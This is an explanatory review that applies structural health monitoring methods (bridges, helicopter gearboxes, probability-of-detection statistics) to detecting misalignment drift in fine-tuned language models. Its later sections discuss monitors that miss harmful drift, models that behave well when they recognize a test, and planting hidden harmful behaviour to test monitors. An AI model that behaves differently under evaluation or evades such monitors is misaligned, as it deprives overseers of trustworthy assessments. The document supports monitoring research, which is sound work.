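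### One threshold rule on three bridges

In *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring*, Yan (2026) applied the same threshold rule to public data from three bridges in service. The detector finds the principal components of healthy vibration, then scores each minute of each sensor's data by how much of it those components fail to reproduce. The threshold for each bridge was the median score on separate healthy data plus 2.5 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, about 0.6% of healthy minutes would score above the threshold.

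| Bridge | Healthy minutes flagged | Minutes flagged in the changed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chillon, concrete viaduct, Switzerland | 23 of 4,136 (0.6%) | No known change |
| KW51, steel railway bridge, Belgium | 6 of 540 (1.1%) | 1,963 of 5,550 (35%) |
| Vänersborg, opening railway bridge, Sweden | 31 of 720 (4.3%) | 9 of 400 (2.3%) |

The false alarm rate on the Chillon viaduct was only 0.56%, even though the air temperature ranged from 7°C to 26°C between late March and early June. But Yan drew the calibration and test recordings at random from the same weeks, so the threshold already reflected the test conditions, and the result does not show how often the monitor would raise false alarms in August or in a frost. The rate is also high for an owner who responds to every flag, because with 11 sensors and one decision a minute, it amounts to about 88 false alarms a day.

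Averaging scores would help. On the KW51 bridge, Yan found that the average scores of whole five-minute recordings separated the healthy and changed conditions almost perfectly, although the test included only 18 healthy recordings and the threshold came from the test data. The healthy data were also recorded after engineers had strengthened the bridge's deficient connections, and the changed data were recorded a year earlier, so a monitor installed at the start would have had only data from the deficient bridge to learn from.

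At Vänersborg, the false-alarm rate was about seven times what a normal distribution would give, so Yan's view that the rates were close to the design level on all three bridges is hard to accept. The detector also missed the damage there, flagging a smaller share of minutes after a member of the counterweight truss fractured than before. Changing the threshold would hardly have helped, because the feature barely responded to the fracture. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the detector flagged only 3.5% of the minutes after the fracture.

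### Helicopter gearboxes

North Sea helicopters have carried vibration monitors since the early 1990s, making this one of the longest tests of alarm thresholds in daily use. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) believes the monitors played a major role in reducing accidents caused by rotor, transmission and engine failures.

The CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018) distinguishes an alert, which calls for investigation, from an alarm, which is an alert that turns out to require maintenance. Operators should expect a monitor to detect at least 70% of the failure modes it covers, a figure that comes from a review in the mid-1990s. Because it may miss the other 30%, such a monitor can only supplement inspections. Alerts should lead to maintenance no more than once in 50 flight hours, and no more than 5% of alerts should become alarms. Taken literally, the 5% target would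 also limit justified maintenance, so it probably refers to false alarms, meaning alerts that lead to unnecessary work.

In 2002, engineers found a large crack in a gear from a Super Puma helicopter's main gearbox. The vibration measurements had shown some trends, but none had triggered an alert. The engineers looked inside only because a second crack had shed a piece of metal, which a detector in the oil picked up. CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes the research that followed. Thresholds based on a single average and standard deviation fit the data poorly, because each gearbox had its own normal level and maintenance often shifted it. The historical data also contained unnoticed faults.

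GE Aviation developed a method for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) that modelled normal behaviour as a mixture of Gaussian distributions and left out groups of readings that looked abnormal. It then combined several vibration measurements into one score and converted the score into a probability of anomaly between 0 and 1. This reduced the number of separate tests and let engineers use the same threshold for every component. Bristow Helicopters tried the method on its Super Puma fleet in 2006 and 2008, and the CAA reports better fault detection and fewer false alerts. The fleet had only 15 helicopters when the research began, and gearbox faults are rare, so the trials probably provide little evidence of how many faults the method would miss.

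An alarm threshold cannot ensure that staff correctly diagnose the cause of an alarm, as the loss of another Super Puma, registered G-REDL, shows. On 1 April 2009, a gear in its main gearbox failed, and all 16 people on board died. According to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011), maintenance staff had found a metal particle on a magnetic detector in the gearbox 36 flying hours earlier, but the steps they took did not identify it as a sign of damage to the gear. The detection systems gave no further warning. The maintenance manual required engineers who found such a particle to open that part of the gearbox and collect any others with a magnet. IMechE's *Crash helicopter's gearbox 'failed' with tragic consequences* reports that the operator began planning to replace the gearbox, but the old one was still in use a week later.

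The vibration monitor had thresholds for 18 of its 98 measurements in the part of the gearbox that failed, and none of those 18 concerned bearings. The AAIB also found that incorrect speed ratios had made one group of bearing measurements invalid, and that the software was analysing some bearings with data from a sensor on a different gearbox. If the memory card that carried the data did not close properly after a flight, the ground computer displayed no alerts, even when the data contained them. Maintenance staff could not have told a healthy gearbox from one with an invalid measurement by looking at the summary screen. An AI developer has the same problem if a monitoring job fails and the dashboard stays green, so the dashboard should also show when the last valid measurement arrived.

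### Betting against the baseline

An ordinary statistical test controls the error rate for one planned look at the data. Testing every day at the 1% level gives a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by treating monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the procedure:

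1. Give each new observation a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's prediction error.
2. Calculate its conformal p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. Start with a wealth of 1 and bet on the next p-value. A bet on small values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p.
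4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a chosen limit c.

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. When nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches c to 1/c, however long the monitoring lasts. With an alarm threshold of c = 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. If a change makes every p-value 0.05, the wealth passes 100 after 13 observations.

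A guarantee on false alarms that covers all future time slows detection. Prinster and colleagues also use a Shiryaev–Roberts version, which instead guarantees that the average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm, is at least c. On three datasets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, this version detected the change after 102 to 156 observations on average. The version with the permanent guarantee took 116 to 190, and an earlier method that tracked prediction errors directly, also with a permanent guarantee, took 537 to 803.

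A standard martingale also reacts to harmless changes. In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in a way that made the predictions more reliable, and the standard martingale still raised alarms. Their method estimates how the mix has changed and reweights the old data to match. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs, p(x), have probably changed too much for reweighting to work, but if only the main martingale does, the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y | x), has probably changed.

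The original theorem was wrong, and Prinster and colleagues have since published a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected version requires that each observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones. Their main application meets this condition, so the experiments remain valid. Successive messages in a conversation probably would not meet it, so a developer might have to sample one answer per conversation. The method also needs the correct outcome for each prediction. For most chatbot answers, an AI judge would have to supply it, and any drift in the judge would look like drift in the model.

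Dolin and colleagues, who cite a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release, propose a simpler sequence for medical AI. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ chosen for the application:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after. The tolerance τ matters because a large enough sample makes even a trivial decline statistically significant. Hospitals set τ to decide how large a decline counts, much as engineers define what counts as damage to a structure. These tests compare two fixed samples, so a hospital that repeats them every month must still divide its error rate among the months or use a sequential method.

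### Safety classifiers under changing traffic

Leong's study is the closest test of these methods on the kind of traffic a language model receives. The main monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 harmfulness scores with a frozen reference, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In each of 800 runs, Leong switched from harmless prompts to shifted ones, most of them harmful. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but in 106 runs it also raised a false alarm, before the switch or on a matching stream with no switch. The test was fairly easy because the new prompts differed so much from the old ones, and it did not measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

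When Leong tested one classifier on a more varied mix of 3,768 harmless prompts, from sources such as general chat, code and creative writing, its false positive rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative sample reduced the rate to 2.6%. The mix was easier than real traffic because Leong had removed prompts that the classifier wrongly considered unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing prompts.

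In a simulation, control charts detected small, lasting changes better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor did. When 12% of the scores came from shifted prompts, CUSUM took 88 prompts to detect the change, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor took 1,421 and detected it in only 55% of streams. CUSUM and EWMA could detect the change when as few as 4% of the scores were shifted, but they needed more than 900 prompts. However, the simulation started every detector exactly when the change began, and it drew the shifted scores from a normal distribution instead of using measured ones. On the mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms in practically every stream in one run, but in only about 6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong could not reconcile the two results. The high rate is plausible because CUSUM is known to be sensitive to errors in the baseline.

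Leong also tried a martingale with the same settings for all four classifiers. It raised false alarms in at most 1% of harmless streams, although those streams reused the 500 scores in its reference. The low false-alarm rate came with weaker detection on Llama Guard, one of the four classifiers, where the martingale detected only 13% of streams in which a fifth of the scores had shifted, compared with 97% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor. Leong does not claim a permanent guarantee for this martingale, because its reference is fixed and the proof does not cover repeated use of the same scores.

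Automatic recalibration after an alarm mostly failed. It was meant to give each prompt a set of possible labels that would still include the right one 90% of the time. The system trained a small model to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a classifier uses to represent text. It then gave more weight to old examples that resembled the new prompts. For three of the four classifiers, the small model separated the two groups perfectly, so every old example received the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Because the weights were equal, the usual diagnostic, the effective number of examples, was at its maximum of 300, which can easily be mistaken for a good result.

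The cause was probably that there were too few examples for the number of dimensions, a problem that also affects the Mahalanobis distance. Reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components raised Llama Guard's success rate on a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) from 55.5% to 88.5%. The failure returned with 128 components. Leong tested this remedy on only one kind of shift, so a developer should check the weights before trusting a recalibrated monitor.

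### Responding to an alarm

It makes sense to investigate the possible causes of an alarm from easiest to hardest to check, starting with a fault in the monitor itself. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (Marafini, Zini and colleagues, 2026) includes faulty sensors in its simulated data because a sensor fault can imitate damage or hide it. AI judges can fail in similar ways. When Leong allowed three reasoning models 16 tokens to return a safety score, they used all the tokens on hidden reasoning and produced no valid scores in 100 attempts. Software that treats an empty reply as a default score would record 100 normal-looking results. To check for scorer faults, a developer can rescore stored answers with known scores and see whether the scores have changed, which would mean the scorer has drifted.

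If the scorer is sound, the next step is to repeat the measurement. The metal detector on G-REDL used a simple form of repetition, recording a warning only after a particle had stayed in contact for 15 seconds. For a language model, new answers to the same prompts show whether the alarm was due to random sampling, and running the prompts on other servers can reveal a serving fault. In its guidance for helicopters, the CAA also provides for a period of close monitoring, with no more than 10 hours between downloads, but warns against using it long term.

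Repeating a test cannot correct a systematic error, because a probe that reacts to a harmless writing style will react to it again. A different kind of evaluation, such as expert review or long simulated tasks, is more informative because it is less likely to make the same mistakes. If that evaluation had the same error rates as the seven-trait monitor and its errors were independent of the monitor's, a second alarm would raise the probability of danger from 33% to 96%, or from 5% to 71% if only 1 checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous.

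The developer also has to decide whether to restrict use of the model during the evaluation, and the same cost rule applies. Suppose leaving a harmful model in service would be ten times as bad as restricting a safe one. Restriction is then worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An alarm that is right 33% of the time therefore justifies restricting the model immediately, but one that is right 5% of the time does not. If the evaluation confirms the harm, the developer can restore the last accepted version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and edit the system prompt to limit the harm in the meantime.

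After a recommendation from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the Civil Aviation Authority revised its guidance so that helicopter operators receive timely reports on the condition of the parts they remove. Without these reports, operators cannot tell whether an alert was correct. AI developers need a similar record of what each investigation found, including the alarms they dismissed, to estimate their false-alarm rate and decide whether to move the threshold.

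## Testing a monitor with deliberate damage

Engineers can measure a monitor's false alarm rate on a healthy structure, but they need a damaged one to learn how much damage it misses. Farrar and colleagues call the resulting problem a Catch-22. Owners will not pay for a monitoring system until someone has shown that it works on a structure in service, but they will not let its developers damage an expensive structure to show it. Researchers could damage the Z24 and I-40 bridges because both were due for demolition. *Probability of detection, localization, and sizing* (Falcetelli, Yue and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 analysis in which Cawley identified the lack of validation methods as a critical obstacle to wider use of SHM.

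Aviation engineers partly get around the problem by growing cracks in cheap laboratory specimens, then seeking certification for one sensor in one part of an aircraft. Sandia Labs, a US research laboratory, ran such a programme with Boeing, Delta Air Lines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a sensor on part of an aircraft wing box. The sensor sticks to the metal and has fine channels on its underside, with every other channel held at low vacuum and the rest at atmospheric pressure. A crack beneath the sensor lets air leak into the vacuum channels.

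### Probability of detection

The probability of detection is the chance that one inspection finds damage of a given size. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, explain the traditional way to estimate it. Engineers inspect at least 40 cracks of known size once each and fit a straight line to the signal as a function of crack size. The probability of detecting a crack of size a is then

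POD(a) = Φ((β₀ + β₁a − t)/σ)

Here β₀ and β₁ are the intercept and slope of the line, t is the alarm threshold, σ is the scatter of the signals around the line, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations.

Suppose the signal averages 2 units per millimetre of crack, with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm threshold is 3. The monitor detects half of 1.5 mm cracks, 84% of 2 mm cracks and 90% of 2.14 mm cracks. Engineers call the size with a 90% chance of detection a₉₀. Lowering the threshold to 2 reduces a₉₀ to 1.64 mm but raises the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 2.3%. For this reason, Falcetelli and colleagues say that comparing two monitors' detection curves is valid only if their false alarm rates are equal.

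An estimate of a₉₀ from a few dozen cracks may be too low, so engineers usually quote a₉₀/₉₅, a larger size set so that they can be 95% confident the true a₉₀ is no higher. Even this standard allows an inspection to miss about one in ten flaws of that size. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that a single inspection may therefore lower the chance of a catastrophic failure only about tenfold, while the FAA requires that chance to be around one in a billion per flight hour.

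Permanently installed sensors complicate the statistics because their repeated readings of a growing crack are not independent. One remedy is to use only the length at which each crack first set off the alarm. Xia and colleagues give these lengths for 13 cracks in beams like those in a helicopter's cabin frame. They range from 4.35 to 6.50 mm, with an average of 5.43 mm and a standard deviation of 0.68 mm. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, a₉₀ is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, or 6.3 mm. To be 95% confident with only 13 cracks, engineers have to use a value about 2.16 standard deviations above the average, which gives an a₉₀/₉₅ of 6.9 mm.

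The choice of distribution can matter more than this. For 19 cracks monitored with a different kind of sensor, a₉₀/₉₅ was 1.7 mm with a normal distribution and 2.5 mm with a lognormal one, and the data were consistent with both. Xia and colleagues suggest using the larger figure unless there is a physical reason to prefer one distribution.

A simpler test uses cracks of one size and counts how many the monitor finds. According to AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of an online handbook on designing structures to tolerate cracks, finding 29 out of 29 demonstrates a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. The monitor fails if it misses one crack, and inspecting the same specimens again doesn't make a sample of 58, because the sample size is the number of different cracks. For yes-or-no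 tests like this, AFGROW also recommends including at least twice as many uncracked sites as cracked ones, to check that the inspectors aren't calling everything a crack.

### Harming a copy

An AI developer can largely avoid the Catch-22 by damaging a copy of a model and leaving the original in service. Kaplan's fine-tuning study, published in October 2026, comes closest to an engineer's detection study. It uses the dose of harmful training data where an engineer would use crack length.

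Kaplan used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. Every training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions. The answers came from a public dataset by Turner and colleagues (2025), which has a correct answer and a subtly harmful one for each question. Kaplan trained Qwen at eleven doses of harmful answers, from 0 to 100%, and Llama at four. Each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones. The amount of training was also the same, so the versions of each model differed only in how many answers were harmful. The 0% version, trained only on correct answers, was the control.

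Two sets of test prompts each had 30 questions, with six paraphrases of every question. One set measured self-interest by testing whether the model declines chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. The other tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. A third set contained 35 plainly harmful requests without paraphrases. Another AI model labelled each answer as aligned or not. Kaplan defined drift as the difference between a version's percentage of aligned answers and the control's.

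Answers to six paraphrases of one question are not independent, just as six inspections of one crack are not. Kaplan therefore treated the question as the independent unit when calculating errors. For some comparisons, treating every answer as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

### How small a change the test can detect

Kaplan ran a null test by having every version answer all the prompts twice, so that any difference between the two sets of answers was noise. Across 40 combinations of model version and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

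A null test cannot expose a scorer's blind spots, because the same scorer rates both sets of answers. Kaplan argues that constant biases cancel when one scorer rates a model before and after a change, so the scorer doesn't need to be more capable than the model. This works as long as the scorer can detect some of the change. In these experiments, the scorer caused 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so a developer who wants more precision should write more questions before paying for a better scorer.

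The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

A measured change is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a measurement to reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

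Thirty questions about self-interest could detect a drift as small as about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on. In Qwen with reasoning off, and in Llama, the answers varied more, and the smallest detectable drift was about 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting a 5-point drift in those cases would take 50 to 140 questions. The test using 35 harmful requests was much less sensitive. With reasoning on, the Qwen control complied with 21% of them and the smallest detectable drift was 14.7 points, so the test would miss a version that complied with 35% more than a fifth of the time.

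When the test finds no change, the developer can report how large a change it might have missed. Kaplan takes the 90% confidence interval and reports the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains it. For Qwen at a 75% dose with reasoning on, the measured drift was −1.2 points and the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. At a 25% dose with reasoning off, the drift was −4.7 points and the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3. That result also counts as "no significant drift", but its bound of 9.2 points is too wide to be reassuring.

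The 2.9-point bound is a little too optimistic because the interval does not include variation between servers. Kaplan compared versions on different servers, and readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another.

Many published results are less precise than Kaplan's. Studies of emergent misalignment in open models often report rates below 1%, and Kaplan calculates that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. A widely used set of test prompts has only eight questions. Asking each one hundreds of times reduces the noise in the answers but doesn't test the model on other questions.

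### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Qwen is the model whose harmful training hardly showed when it reasoned before answering. The table shows how much self-interest scores drifted, in percentage points, and how Qwen's activations moved along a trait direction for power-seeking.

| Dose | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's power-seeking activations, share of full shift |
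|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not trained | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not trained | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

At a 75% dose, the score moved by 1 point with reasoning on and by 30 points with it off. On held-out medical questions, the 75% version gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% of the time with it off, so it had learned from the harmful examples.

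Kaplan took the activation readings with reasoning off, before the model had written anything. The readings agree with the reasoning-off answers partly because both come from the same condition, and they do not show what happens inside the model while it reasons.

It is not clear why reasoning hides the drift. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's earlier safety training another chance to take effect. It also raises every version's score, including the control's, from 84% with no reasoning to 97% with up to 4,096 tokens. This leaves less room for differences near the top of the scale, but the effect is too small to account for a gap of 30 points. The model does not appear to have been concealing bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than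 2% of replies. Kaplan proposes fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included, which would test the first explanation.

Whatever the cause, a developer who tested only with reasoning on would have approved the 75% version, so the test should cover operating settings. Xia and colleagues require the same for aircraft sensors. If a sensor has to work between −18°C and 49°C, the detection study has to account for that range.

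The treatment of unfinished answers is another such setting. Qwen sometimes used up its 8,000 tokens before answering, and Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. This happened at least once on 30% of the prompts for the control and 40% for the 100% version, but almost never for the unmodified model. In a later experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after at most 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. The 75% version then showed a drift of about 4 points, so discarding the longest attempts probably hid some of the drift.

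Unfinished answers can also be a signal, which a monitor that scores only finished answers would miss. Kaplan gave the unmodified Qwen a prompt containing 100 earlier exchanges in which it appeared to have given harmful medical advice. Qwen's self-interest score hardly changed, but it left 55 of 790 test prompts unanswered, compared with none after 100 exchanges containing correct advice.

### What the control leaves out

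Fine-tuning on correct advice also did some damage. With reasoning off, the Qwen control's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the unmodified model's, and the Llama control's was 19 points lower. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory, though Qi and colleagues had already reported the same side effect. Measuring drift from the control leaves out this loss, so a developer deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model should also compare it with the unmodified model.

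Harmless training moved the activations even more. Training on correct advice moved Qwen along the power-seeking direction by roughly twice as much as the harmful answers added, yet this control model's self-interest score did not get worse. The readings also depended on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Two versions trained on the same data with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, whereas changing which prompts were used altered the readings by only 1% to 3%.

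For a monitor that reads activations, each training run is therefore like a different crack, while checkpoints from a single run are more like repeated inspections of the same crack. The miss rates that Nghiem and colleagues report per checkpoint probably rest on fewer independent cases than there are checkpoints.

Kaplan's published figures are enough to estimate a rough probability-of-detection curve, though Kaplan does not draw one. At a 25% dose with reasoning off, the minimum detectable drift was 8.0 points, implying a standard error of about 2.9. If the true drift equals the measured 4.7 points, the test would detect it about 38% of the time. At a 50% dose, it would almost always detect the drift. The test would reach a 90% chance of detection at a dose between 25% and 50% with reasoning off, and between 75% and 90% with reasoning on.

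This estimate doesn't account for differences between training runs, and Kaplan trained only one model at most of the doses. To match the aircraft standard, a developer could train 29 separate models at one dose, with different seeds and preferably different harmful examples, and require the monitor to detect all 29. Following AFGROW's advice on uncracked sites would add at least 58 harmless models. Nobody appears to have run such a test on a language model. It would be expensive for a large model but should be affordable for one with 8 billion parameters and 6,000 training examples.

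AFGROW's handbook also helps in choosing doses. In a yes-or-no test, cracks that inspectors always find or always miss add little information about the detection curve, so most specimens should have cracks of intermediate size, which inspectors find only some of the time. Many experiments on emergent misalignment use only fully harmful training sets, which would test a monitor only on severe damage.

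### Lower doses

A smaller, exploratory experiment suggests that activations can be used to detect much lower doses. The researcher fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same medical dataset, at doses of 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. For each dose, the researcher measured how far the activations had shifted from those of a model trained only on correct advice, using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two sets of activations. A 5% dose produced 28% of the full shift, and a 10% dose produced 45%. AI judges that read the answers detected almost nothing until the dose reached 100%, or 50% with test prompts that another AI model had optimized for the purpose.

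Kaplan's readings moved much later. At a 7.5% dose, Qwen's power-seeking, honesty and corrigibility readings had moved by no more than 1% of their full shift. Harmlessness had moved by 23%, but it had the smallest full shift of any trait, so its percentages are the noisiest.

The two experiments used different models and measured different things. A trait reading records movement in one chosen direction, so random movements can cancel out. A cosine distance counts movement in every direction and is never negative, so even two models trained on correct advice with different seeds would be some distance apart. The exploratory experiment has no reported null test of that kind. Given how much Kaplan's readings varied between seeds, some of the 28% could be training noise. Fine-tuning a second model on correct advice alone would show how much.

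Even if the whole shift is real, nobody has shown that a 5% dose makes these models more harmful. Kaplan's results are a reason to take such a shift seriously. At a 75% dose, Qwen's activations had moved most of the way while its answers still looked normal with reasoning on, and turning reasoning off revealed the harm. No one has yet found a setting that reveals harm at very low doses.

### Planted drift and real drift

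Deliberate damage may be easier to detect than damage that occurs naturally. The torch cut in the highway bridge, for example, was too wide to open and close like a fatigue crack. Xia and colleagues warn that a test on flat plates measures the chance of finding cracks in flat plates, and that anyone who applies the result elsewhere has to justify doing so. They add that a sensor should detect cracks as well after ten years of flight as on the day it was installed, which a short laboratory test can't establish.

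Training a model on harmful medical advice has a similar weakness as a test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 deliberately altered models, including models trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice, and found that training on such narrow subjects leaves traces that are easy to read. An ordinary update draws on far more varied data, so its traces may be fainter or more mixed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results from deliberately altered models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the models. The paper proposes checking whether such a model's activations look natural before relying on it.

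Kaplan repeated the comparison with risky and prudent financial advice, which offers some protection against results that hold only for one dataset. The self-interest score fell by 41 points in Llama, more than it had with medical advice, but by only 6 in Qwen with reasoning on. The Qwen result was no longer significant once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. Kaplan did not test provider updates or models trained by someone trying to evade the monitor.

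Ordinary updates also have no dose. If a provider changes a model's training data, reward signal and safety training at once, no single percentage describes how much of the update was harmful. Stating a monitor's sensitivity as a change in behaviour, such as 3 points on the self-interest score, is therefore more useful than stating it as a dose. AFGROW notes a related limit for aircraft inspections, where the 90/95 figure does not show how large a crack may remain afterwards, because that also depends on how common cracks of each size were beforehand. Nobody knows how common harmful drift of each size is in AI updates.

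### When a model recognizes the test

A trained model, unlike a bridge, might adapt to being monitored by learning to behave well only when it recognizes a test, either as a side effect of training or as a strategy. Kaplan cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to do this and could then make it behave in a test as it did with users by adjusting its activations. The problem also affects real evaluations. Kaplan describes a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

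Two AI judges gave Kaplan's own prompts an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. Across the 30 self-interest questions, however, how test-like a question looked had practically no correlation with how much the answers drifted. Kaplan also counted how often the models mentioned being tested in their reasoning. The unmodified Qwen and all the versions trained on medical advice did so on 11% to 15% of the prompts. The share rose to 75% when the prompt contained 100 harmful exchanges, the condition in which the self-interest score did not change.

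Kaplan thinks these results limit the concern, at least for drift that nobody is deliberately hiding. But they are weak evidence, because nearly all the questions looked like tests. The comparison was between fairly obvious tests and very obvious ones, with no real user questions. The result with 100 harmful exchanges is also ambiguous. The examples may have had no effect on the model's self-interest, or the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Knecht and colleagues (2026), whom Kaplan cites, found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, which favours the less worrying reading.

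To reduce the risk, Kaplan suggests drawing test prompts unpredictably from real use and reading the model's activations as well as its answers. The study tested neither method on a model that was deliberately hiding its drift. A developer could build such a model, for example by training a copy to give harmful advice only when a question does not look like a test, and then see whether the monitor catches it.

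## Monitoring a model while it is being trained

A deployed model is supposed to stay the same between releases, so any lasting drift needs an explanation, but training is meant to change the model. In almost any training run that is working, a half-trained model will have drifted from a baseline taken before training, so a developer can't treat drift alone as a sign of a problem.

Nghiem and colleagues tested an alarm based only on how far a model's activations had moved along the main axis of drift. They fine-tuned four models for 626 steps on ordinary instruction-following data. The models' answers stayed harmless throughout, but the alarm wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

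Engineers face a similar problem with a bridge under construction, because each new span changes its mass and stiffness. They have to compare the measured frequencies with values calculated for that stage of the work. No theory predicts a language model's activations after 200 steps of training, but a developer can measure them on harmless training runs and include the step number in a regression, much as engineers include temperature.

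Nghiem and colleagues tried something close to this, although they do not draw the parallel. They added a long harmless run to the calibration data, then trained a classifier on the distance along the axis, the step number and the distance per step. On new 626-step runs, the classifier flagged every dangerous checkpoint. It flagged none of the harmless ones in three models and 2.8% in Gemma. These results were sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from a probability of 50% to 60% made the classifier miss 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and lowering it to 40% made it flag 25% of Qwen's harmless ones.

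### From drift to a misalignment rate

For ordinary fine-tuning runs, which were much shorter, Nghiem and colleagues used all seven trait directions. The monitor works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, extract the seven directions from the model.
2. Every 10 training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations at the chosen layer. The set has 25 prompts each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 that press the model to agree with something.
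3. Project the average onto each direction and subtract the value from before training. Divide by the size of the original activations, which differs up to 80-fold between models. The result is seven numbers, one for each trait.
4. Use a regressor, a statistical model fitted to earlier runs, to convert the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers.
5. Flag the checkpoint if the predicted rate is above 6%.

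Fitting the regressor takes the most work. Each of the four models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, needed its own regressor. The calibration runs used four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless set with some answers that comply with harmful requests. The researchers used three random seeds per dataset, with 13 checkpoints per run, for a total of 156 checkpoints per model. At each checkpoint, the model answered 72 open-ended questions, which produced about 11,000 answers per model. GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100. Answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned, and the researchers excluded refusals, stray code and incoherent text.

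In structural monitoring terms, this is supervised learning. It estimates the severity of damage as well as its presence, so it needs examples of damage, which is consistent with the third of the original seven axioms.

### Results on new datasets

The test used three datasets that the regressors had not seen: risky financial advice, subtly harmful professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Other researchers had designed the number sequences to cause misalignment, but the sequences did not misalign these models, so they served as a harmless case. The 36 test runs gave 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The table compares the monitor with simpler signals, each converted into a predicted rate in the same way.

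| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven traits, linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
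| Size of the weight change, all layers together | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The best version missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 safe ones. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so Nghiem and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole runs. The 95% intervals were 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false positives.

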